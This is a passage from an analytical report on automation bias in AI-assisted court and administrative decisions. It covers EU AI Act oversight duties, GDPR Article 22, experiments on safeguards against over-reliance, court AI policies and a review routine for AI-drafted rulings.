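For preparatory tasks, the Commission's test depends heavily on how close the output is to the final decision. This is a sensible guide to how much damage an error could do if someone accepted it, but not to how likely someone is to accept it. The number of cases that a tool causes a court to decide wrongly is

cases with a serious error × share of errors accepted × share of accepted errors that change the result.

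In a hypothetical court with 1,000 cases, a drafting tool and a transcription tool each make a serious error in 100. Judges read the drafts warily and accept 30 of the drafting errors. Two-thirds of those change the result, so 20 cases get the wrong result. Almost nobody replays the recordings, so the court accepts 90 of the transcription errors. If only one in five of those changes the result, 18 cases get the wrong result.

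Closeness to the decision affects the last factor. Over-reliance, the middle factor, may be highest for the tools that seem most clerical, because people treat their output as fact. The European Commission acknowledges that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights, but answers that the purpose of transcription is still only to record what was said.

Chronologies raise a similar problem. Software that lists events without comment still selects which ones to include, even though it looks neutral. In the earlier dispute over unpaid rent, a chronology might include three missed payments and omit the tenant's email about the broken heating.

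Using software to check a finished draft for gaps could also cause omission errors. The software is useful if it reminds a judge of a question she forgot, but if it finds nothing, she may conclude that nothing is missing and not reread the file.

The same difficulty arises with officials. According to the European Commission, a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular benefit claim is high-risk because its answers materially influence her decision. Software that summarises medical reports for such a decision is exempt because it only condenses information, and the caseworker "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding.

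That exemption relies on the caseworker reviewing the relevant information, and automation bias makes that review doubtful. A caseworker who opens only the passages that the summary links to may sincerely believe that she has reviewed everything relevant. A tool that summarises a conversation with an applicant is exempt on a similar basis, because the caseworker was present and "is able to check" the summary, but people who are able to check often don't.

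Formally, this is consistent with the rule that a human reviewer cannot change a system's classification, because the draft allows providers to use the type of human involvement as evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory. But in practice, the caseworker's check helps keep the tool out of the high-risk category, and the provider does not have to show that caseworkers carry out the check.

In asylum cases, the Commission would exempt tools that summarise interviews neutrally, because it treats this task as preparatory. The tool must not assess the applicant's credibility, suggest an outcome or add anything the applicant did not say. The draft's examples do not mention omissions. A tool like the one in the British pilot, where specialists had to screen out faulty summaries, would probably qualify for the exemption in the EU if its provider intended the summaries to be neutral.

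A small difference in function can also change how the Act classifies software for police interviews. If the software transcribes an interview and marks where the speaker's voice rises or speeds up, but draws no conclusion about honesty, it falls outside the entry on lie detectors. It may still count as emotion recognition, which has its own entry. An officer who sees the marks could easily use them to judge the speaker's honesty.

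### The argument for a narrow category

Almost any tool can shape a decision. A search engine determines which case appears first, and a scanner can skip a page. If the possibility of over-reliance were enough to make a system high-risk, nearly all court software would qualify, including tools that help courts clear their backlogs. The Commission says the Act's list of high-risk uses is limited to spare most systems an unnecessary burden. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the Commission had estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

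Proneness to automation bias would also be hard to use as a legal test. It depends partly on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls and the provider often cannot see. The same drafting tool might be safe in a court where judges have an hour for each case but dangerous in one where they have five minutes. A provider needs to know its duties before it sells the tool, and by then it knows the tool's intended purpose.

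Data protection law and the rules of court procedure still protect people when a system is exempt from high-risk status, and a party can challenge a faulty transcript on appeal. Before this software existed, the law managed mistakes by human typists and clerks without regulating the equipment they used.

These are good reasons to classify systems by purpose. They are less convincing reasons for exemptions that depend on a caseworker's check, because the provider then benefits from an untested assumption about human behaviour. The Commission could keep those exemptions but ask providers for evidence that caseworkers notice what a summary omits. That would cost far less than treating every summary tool as high-risk.

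### When a judge uses a general chatbot

Judges and their staff sometimes use AI tools that were not designed for courts, as in the New Jersey and Mississippi cases. The AI Act does not apply to American courts, but European judges have access to the same tools.

Suppose a judge in Lyon pastes the parties' arguments into a general chatbot and asks for a draft ruling. Whether the chatbot is a high-risk AI system depends mainly on how its provider presents it, because the Commission does not consider a court's use of a system decisive.

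The chatbot is high-risk if the provider advertises it to judges for drafting rulings. The European Commission would also treat it as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding judicial use in the terms of service does not avoid this status if the provider's advertising promotes that use. The gap is therefore much smaller than it would be if only specialised legal products counted.

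The gap remains where a provider clearly excludes judicial use in all its materials. A judge's request then falls outside the intended purpose and does not make the chatbot high-risk, even if the chatbot writes the same draft as a specialised product. The draft guidelines require the provider to describe the limits on use clearly and consistently, but the passage on general-purpose systems does not mention blocking such requests. If the final version keeps this approach, many providers will probably rewrite their terms and advertising but leave the chatbot able to draft judgments, because this is cheaper than complying with the high-risk duties.

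The entry on courts does not cover lawyers' tools, because lawyers do not act on a judge's behalf. In a case like the Georgia divorce, where the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order with the fake citations, the entry would not cover her software even if its maker had designed it for legal drafting. The entry does cover a tool intended to help arbitrators decide disputes, but coverage is uncertain when an arbitrator uses a general chatbot, as it is for the judge in Lyon.

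Article 25 of the Act provides a partial remedy. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court administration that turned a general model into a drafting assistant for its judges would probably take on these duties, as would the builders of a European JudgeGPT.

It is less clear whether one judge changes a chatbot's purpose by typing a request. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If she does, she or her court could owe duties that the legislature designed for software companies. If she does not, and the provider has properly excluded judicial use, nobody owes the litigants the Act's high-risk safeguards, including the one that mentions automation bias.

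## What does the AI Act require against automation bias, and of whom?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, such as a court or benefits agency, must choose and equip those people. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duty, although the deployer controls many of its causes.

### What providers must make possible

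Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button

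Article 14(4)(b) describes automation bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It places particular emphasis on systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers, which include most of the high-risk tools that judges and caseworkers use.

The powers to override and stop a system help only if someone suspects an error. People can stop a machine when they see it malfunction, but a draft ruling that omits a precedent looks the same as a complete one. Awareness of automation bias is supposed to prompt the judge to check the draft even when nothing looks wrong.

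A provider can meet these requirements with features built into the system, measures it tells the deployer to take, or both. For example, a drafting tool might show the source beside each sentence, and its provider might instruct the court to have judges read the file before they open the draft. The Act does not prescribe either measure, and requires only that the measures chosen suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

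### What courts and agencies must do

Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that competence requires training that includes cases in which the system is known to be wrong. It also suggests that authority requires letting staff whose managers count completed cases override the system without harming their careers. By this standard, Catalan officials who use RisCanvi have weak authority, because they need a colleague's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept it.

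Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a listed system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them it is being used. A litigant would therefore learn that the court had used a drafting tool. The notice might prompt her lawyer to check the ruling's citations, but it does not entitle her to see the draft.

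The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and it sets no minimum time per case. It is unclear whether a court that trained its judges thoroughly but allowed them five minutes for each draft would breach the duty to provide "necessary support". Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act in *Better together?* for lacking rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

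### A second pair of eyes for face searches

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as police face searches. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests.

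When police use a recognition system to search recorded footage, Article 26(10) still bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the system's output. This would forbid an arrest on a face match alone, but the word "solely" could allow an arrest based on a match and weak corroboration, such as a witness picking the software's candidate from a photo lineup.

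Police must also record each use in the case file, which would make it harder to present a face match to a judge as an ordinary "identification", as happened in the Ohio case. For a targeted search for a suspect, police must normally request approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. But they do not need approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The American wrongful arrests mostly began with searches of that kind.

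### Where the wording came from

The European Commission's first proposal, dated April 21, 2021, already referred to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain the reference. The European Parliament's opinion goes into more detail than the Act. It warns that people may trust AI more than themselves, that putting a person in the loop is not a feasible remedy in every case, and that people who rely on AI miss chances to practise their own skills. The Parliament wanted systems designed for safety as well as trained overseers. The Act's final recitals contain no comparable explanation of automation bias.

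Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly names one. They suggest that the choice may reflect a preference for human autonomy, with the legislature tolerating some human mistakes as long as people still make the decisions.

This preference can lead to worse decisions. A provider could try to satisfy Article 14(4)(b) by putting warnings on every output. Suppose the warnings lead a caseworker to correct three more wrong recommendations in every 100 claims, but also to replace five right ones with wrong decisions. The provider could cite its warnings as evidence of compliance, even though two more claimants in every 100 would get the wrong decision.

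### Three weaknesses in the awareness duty

Laux and Ruschemeier's first criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least not the only right one. Automation bias depends partly on the interface and the instructions, which the provider controls. But it also depends on how tired or conscientious the overseer is, and on workload, training, accountability and the working environment, which the deployer controls. A provider can't reduce a court's backlog, for example.

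They propose to close this gap by reading "competence" and "training" in Article 26(2) to include awareness of automation bias, since the Act treats the bias as important enough to name. Deployers would then share the duty as far as they control the causes. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly, and a court administration could dispute it.

The second problem is that awareness may not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. Yet in Skitka's second flight experiment, students who had heard an explanation of automation bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Some promising measures, such as giving judges more time for each draft, also do not involve awareness.

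Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so providers must take measures that work. This reading would make the duty much stronger, but Article 14(4)(b) itself refers only to awareness, and a provider facing a fine would cite that wording.

The third difficulty is proof. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that automation bias caused it. Psychologists usually establish a bias through many observations under controlled conditions, which would be slow and expensive to recreate for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs.

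Time stamps would show that a judge did not read a 20-page draft if she approved it 40 seconds after opening it, but if she took 40 minutes, they would not show whether she had checked every citation or none. The log may also have been deleted before an appeal is decided, because deployers must keep it for only six months and an appeal can easily take longer.

Even good records do not establish whether the overseer should have rejected the output. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring system whose provider promises to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75%, which is unfair by the provider's measure. But the overseer might reasonably disagree, since one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such figures. Without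 agreement on whether the selection was unfair, nobody can say whether the overseer over-relied on the system by accepting it.

The problem is worse in court decisions, because the only way to test the outcome of one legal procedure is through another. The objection is weaker for invented citations, because a series of them in signed rulings would be strong evidence that oversight had failed, whatever the psychological cause.

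Regulators face a similar problem when they check compliance before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that authorities can check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy against checklists and thresholds, but that these methods are hard to apply to a requirement that oversight be effective.

### Could technical standards fill the gap?

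Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. If the standard on oversight required only a warning in the manual, a provider who included one would have a strong defence.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their safeguards as the evidence changed. This reference would also cover other biases, including algorithm aversion, so a provider could not just push users towards rejecting everything. It might take the form of a checklist of causes and remedies approved by psychologists. Testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias would be better, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies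 would impose the cost.

The proposal is more realistic than amending the Act, and it avoids locking current psychological findings into law. But it leaves a difficult decision to whoever interprets the research. Experiments on officials have produced conflicting results, so a provider could cite the studies that found no automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may also capture the standard-setting process.

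The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but they were still late in the summer of 2026. The regulation that amended the Act in July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives this delay as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could address automation bias sooner than the standards do. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization is also developing general guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105.

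### Can judges do the overseeing?

A court that buys a drafting tool may well assign its oversight to the judges who use it, since they have to review each draft anyway. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this role and concludes that it is too much for them to handle alone. Banks proposes a different way of involving judges in oversight, intended to meet the Act's requirements while protecting judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

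AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project, warns that judges may use their discretion over the same system in different ways. Litigants with similar cases could then be treated differently, and the courts would lose whatever consistency the system offered.

A single judge also sees too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose a tool omits an important precedent in 2% of tenancy disputes. A judge who decides 50 such disputes a year will encounter the fault about once, and will probably miss it. Auditors who examine 5,000 disputes across the country will have about 100 examples. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, and some anomalies are visible only at that scale.

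*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) objects on conceptual grounds, defining an overseer as someone prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, without being a required step in every decision. A judge who must sign each ruling is a required step, and signing does not make her an overseer. She could also serve as an overseer, but she would need time and information to do so.

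*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes giving oversight to dedicated bodies that both work on a system's design and review its use. These bodies could look for missing precedents across thousands of cases. But they could not replace the judge's own check, because reviewers of overall performance discover harm to a particular litigant late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining levels of oversight and reserving individual approval for cases that involve high stakes or vulnerable people.

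Institutional oversight could also threaten judicial independence. If an oversight body recorded how often each judge rejected the tool's drafts, judges might fear that an unusual rate would count against them. The body could avoid much of this risk by auditing the tool's output and publishing only combined figures on how judges used it.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that human intervention remains one of the protections under the contract and consent exceptions.

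In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a caseworker approve every recommendation. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the article applies when the final decision was decisively based on the earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

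Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. An agency could train its caseworkers, warn them about automation bias and let them override the system. If the caseworkers still let the system's recommendations determine the outcome, the decisions might legally count as automated. Automation bias could therefore affect which rules apply to a benefits claim, even though Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention it.

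A high agreement rate alone would not prove that a caseworker based her decisions on the tool. One who reads each file and reaches her own view may agree with an accurate tool in 97 of 100 cases, and one who reads only the recommendation may have the same rate. To defend its decisions, an agency would need some record of what its caseworkers looked at, and an investigation under the AI Act would need much the same evidence.

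### When the duties apply

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to the listed high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendment did not change the wording of either article. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the lack of harmonised standards.

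Different rules apply to systems already on the market or in use by that date. Courts probably count as public authorities, and the table is based on that assumption.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New drafting tool, first sold after December 2, 2027 | Immediately |
| Older tool intended for courts, design unchanged | By August 2, 2030 |
| Older tool with a significant design change after December 2, 2027 | After the change |
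| Older tool intended only for private arbitrators, design unchanged | Not at all |

The August 2030 deadline appears in a provision about older systems, so a new tool for courts should have to comply from the start, although Cooley presents the deadline as applying to high-risk systems intended for public authorities in general. Cooley also says the transition covers types and models of system, not individual copies. A provider could therefore keep selling an unchanged older tool after December 2027, and a court that bought it in 2028 might have until 2030 to comply.

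For generative assistants, much depends on what counts as a significant design change. Providers often replace a product's language model without changing its screens and menus. The new model may make different errors, so judges would have to relearn what to distrust. That is a good reason to treat the replacement as significant, but the amended provision does not settle the question.

A weaker duty already applies, and it is not limited to high-risk systems. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. At first they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Since July 27, 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislature relaxed the duty because it considered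 a strict one unsuitable for some organisations and a burden on small firms.

Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, expects organisations to comply with the literacy duty by documenting training and awareness programmes, without having to certify anyone's competence. The stricter requirements of Article 26(2) will still apply to high-risk systems. But a court whose staff use transcription software or a chatbot that is not high-risk will have only the literacy duty, and can meet it without finding out whether anyone checks the output.

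## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

Researchers have tested several safeguards to help people catch more of a machine's errors, but rarely on legal work and hardly ever on judges. A safeguard can reduce over-reliance by making people reluctant to take any advice, so it also matters whether they still follow good advice.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A judge who reaches a provisional view before seeing a system's output has something to compare it with. Forensic examiners use a similar method, linear sequential unmasking, in which they study the evidence before receiving information that might bias them. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends a version of it for mental health experts and warns that self-awareness alone does not prevent bias. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, similarly suggests that fellow judges review the record and hear argument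 before turning to AI, because a chatbot tends to support whatever conclusion the question implies.

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, a task similar to some court work. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

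In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, answering first also did little to protect people once they saw the machine's rating. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found something similar with a language model in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Their 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. When ordinary advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, they switched to it 56% of the time. Because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot show how much doing so helped.

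Deciding before seeing the AI's output adds little work to a ruling, because the judge has to read the file anyway. She can write half a page with her provisional outcome, her main reason and the evidence the ruling must address. The method does not suit transcription, because the official has no earlier view to record.

### Making people pause

Bo and colleagues compared four versions of the same advice. One added a sentence telling people to verify the advice, and another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. A third gave the argument but left people to work out the answer. The figures below cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

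| Version of the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Without a stated answer | 37% | 42% |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced over-reliance, and the disclaimer's effect was borderline. People rejected correct advice more often with withholding and highlighting, but none of the safeguards changed this rate by a statistically significant amount.

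Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose a remedy cuts over-reliance by *a* percentage points and raises under-reliance by *b*. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it helps only when the machine is wrong in more than

*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

of the disagreements. Withholding the answer cut over-reliance by 19 points and raised under-reliance by 8, so the threshold is about 30%. For highlighting it is 44%. These are rough figures, but they show why a remedy that suits an unreliable tool can make decisions worse with a good one.

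Withholding the answer also takes time. In a second task, participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long when the answer was withheld as when they received ordinary advice. A court could try a milder form, in which the tool sets out the evidence and arguments but doesn't suggest an outcome.

Another option is to interrupt the user before the tool writes anything. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Making them examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. But participants thought a different design, based on "what if" questions, was more helpful. A court should therefore not choose a safeguard by asking staff which one they like.

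Showing users an AI agent's assumptions may not be enough to reduce over-reliance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Forced pauses can also become routine. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that such pauses may even worsen automation bias in some settings, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

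### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Warnings are easy to give and can help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified 60 images of fictitious tissue samples with advice from a biased AI system, then 25 alone. In the first experiment, telling people that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong reduced their tendency to follow wrong advice more than telling them that 80% were correct. It also made them less likely to copy the system's bias when they later worked alone.

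In the third experiment, the warning helped somewhat, but people with AI advice still made more errors than those without it. The AI's mistakes were systematic and fairly easy to see, which gave the unassisted group an advantage it might not have with a better tool or a harder task.

Of the versions tested in Bo and colleagues' experiment, only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. It did so on the logic questions but not on the bean questions, and participants saw it only a few times. A judge who sees the same disclaimer under every draft will probably stop reading it. A specific warning, such as "one in 20 of this tool's citations is wrong", might hold her attention longer, but the court would first have to measure the error rate.

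Training also has limits. In Skitka's flight experiment, explaining automation bias to participants reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). The Pakistani trial did not measure whether its course made judges check AI output more.

Highlighting doubtful words can mislead users, although it seems better targeted. A word may have a low probability only because the model could have chosen a synonym, and an outdated legal rule can go unmarked because the model gave it a high probability. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw highlighted advice gained more confidence when they were wrong to follow or ignore it than when they were right to do so. They also rated it as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice.

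### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation helps people catch errors only if they can check it. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In law, checking an explanation often means redoing the research.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links separately. Its 308 participants received difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong.

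| What the chatbot supplied | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made right and wrong answers more persuasive, while links helped people tell them apart. Many AI legal assistants supply both explanations and links, but people who saw both accepted wrong answers almost as often as people who saw only the answer. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

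Links help less than they could because many people ignore them. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent roughly twice as long per question.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages, but a legal tool can link to a real case that does not support its claim. A link to the exact passage would make that easier to detect, because the judge would not have to search a 40-page judgment. She would still need to read the surrounding text, since an accurate passage can omit an exception stated in the next paragraph.

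Kim and colleagues noticed that some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. A contradiction in a draft can therefore alert a judge to an error, and a judge who asks the chatbot to smooth the text may lose that clue.

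*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a system that gives evidence for and against each possible outcome instead of recommending one. This suits courts well because judges are used to weighing opposing cases. But it requires more reading, and a tool that misses a precedent may miss it for both sides.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A court can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in practice drafts. *EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test with an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

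Noticing an error did not always change the decision. Experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, barely more than the 17% they revised after a correct output. A court running a similar test should therefore check the final ruling as well as what the reviewer flagged.

Small tests give imprecise results. If a judge catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. A court can get a more useful figure by pooling results from many judges, which also avoids ranking individuals. Tests should include omissions as well as false citations, because omissions are harder to catch. People who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the results may overstate how many errors they normally catch.

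Planted errors might also counter learned carelessness by giving reviewers a reason to stay alert, though the experiment on teaching videos did not test this. Courts should keep planted errors out of live cases, where a missed one could harm a litigant.

### A second reader

Adding a person does not guarantee a second check, as Skitka's study of pairs of students showed. A colleague who reads only the finished draft gets the same fluent text with the same omissions. She is more likely to notice an omission if she reads the file first, but that can double the work of review. Courts could reserve this fuller review for cases with high stakes or an unrepresented party.

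Software is a cheaper second reader than a person. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because they missed different errors. The seven that none caught were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would matter to a judge with limited time.

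Liu and colleagues tested citation checkers on legal briefs with planted errors. According to Williams, the checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The checkers reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. A court can reasonably use software to check whether cases exist and have its staff focus on what the cases decided.

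### What courts have adopted

Court policies rely mainly on bans, verification and disclosure. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, issued in July 2025, allows AI but cautions against delegating decisions to it. Judges in England and Wales received their first guidance on AI in December 2023. Williams analyses in detail the New York court system's policy for its judges and staff.

California has gone further with Senate Bill 574, which passed both houses without a dissenting vote and became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). It forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. Lawyers must also disclose when they use generative AI to produce court documents, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026).

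| Policy | Limits on tasks | Verification | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, interim guidance | Cautions against delegating decisions | Recommended | Left to the user to consider |
| England and Wales, first guidance | Advises against public chatbots for legal research and analysis | Required | Not generally required of judges |
| New York courts' internal policy | Judges may delegate drafting but not judgment; general-purpose tools unsuitable for legal writing and research | Judges should validate output independently | Courts keep staff's prompts for audit |
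| California's SB 574 | Lawyers may not delegate legal practice | Required for every citation | Required of lawyers |

The California law also covers arbitrators. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574*, a law firm's account of an earlier version, says that arbitrators must be able to verify sources independently of the AI tool and take responsibility for every part of an award. This rule addresses what went wrong in the Quebec arbitration. For court filings, Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports a late change from "the" to "an" attorney responsible for the document, which suggests that one lawyer on a team can do the checking.

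Other schemes sort uses by risk. The National Center for State Courts, which advises US state courts, uses four tiers, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Drafting emails is minimal-risk, while drafting opinions and legal research are moderate-risk and need active checks for accuracy. Sentencing recommendations are high-risk and need a human decision, and automated decisions about imprisonment are unacceptable. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, classify drafting judgments as high-risk.

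Brazil is a civil-law country whose courts are building their own generative assistants. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that a 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice bans some uses of AI, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk.

No published evaluation appears to show that any of these policies reduces errors. Some evidence suggests that written rules fail when nobody enforces them. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. Bans can also fail unnoticed, as the New Jersey intern's case showed.

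Disclosure may help opponents decide what to check, but it does not make anyone check. Courts also disagree about its value. The R Street Institute reports that the federal court for northern Texas requires disclosure on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York discourages such requirements. New York's stored prompts could be more useful for research, because auditors could compare a tool's answers with the rulings that followed.

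### Is "careful review" enough?

Williams argues that some rules require careful review, which nobody can yet do well. To decide how much to check, a reader needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies report how often a few tools fail, but they do not grade the severity of the failures or measure how often reviewers catch errors in legal work.

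The value of a check depends on how common the error is, how often the check catches it, and how likely the error is to change the result. In an invented example, five in 100 drafts contain a false citation and ten in 100 omit an important precedent. Ten minutes of checking citations finds 95% of the false ones, and ten minutes of fresh research finds 30% of the omissions. Checking citations therefore catches 4.75 errors per 100 drafts, and research catches three. But if an omission is twice as likely as a false citation to change the result, research prevents more wrong rulings. Without such figures, a judge with ten spare minutes has to guess which check to do.

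Without this evidence, Williams writes, institutions rely instead on procedures such as training, checklists and approval lists. In New York, official approval means a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. Other guidance tells legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. People without lawyers may have to certify filings they cannot assess.

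*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks without such guidance. They were often highly confident while missing hidden defects, partly because they ran generic checks that could not expose those defects. A judge who rereads a draft for clarity and consistency may be making the same mistake.

The R Street Institute, by contrast, argues that new review rules for lawyers are redundant, because professional conduct rules already require accurate citations, and lawyers overstated arguments and cited irrelevant cases long before AI. A patchwork of court orders also adds costs that could cancel AI's benefits. Appeals are another check, and one exposed the fake cases in the Georgia divorce.

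This reply is convincing about responsibility, since a lawyer who cites an invented case already breaches an existing duty and a separate AI rule adds little. Courts also never demanded a measured error rate for law clerks. But a judge can learn a particular clerk's weaknesses over a year, whereas a provider may change an AI model without changing its name. Lawyers have a professional duty to find errors, but that duty does not help them do so. Appeals work best for errors that the losing party can see and afford to contest, and the R Street Institute itself notes that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors.

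The two positions are compatible in practice. Courts could rely on existing duties to decide who is responsible, and shift their effort from new certification rules to testing tools and reviewers.

### A routine for a draft ruling

The following routine combines the remedies above for a judge who wants a generative assistant to draft a ruling, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
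|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the file and hear the parties before using AI | Facts that a later draft omits or slants | Evidence nobody filed |
| 2. Write down a provisional outcome, the reasons and the key evidence | A draft that changes the issues or the result | The judge's own misunderstanding |
| 3. Search a case database without the assistant | Precedents the draft omits | Precedents that use different terms |
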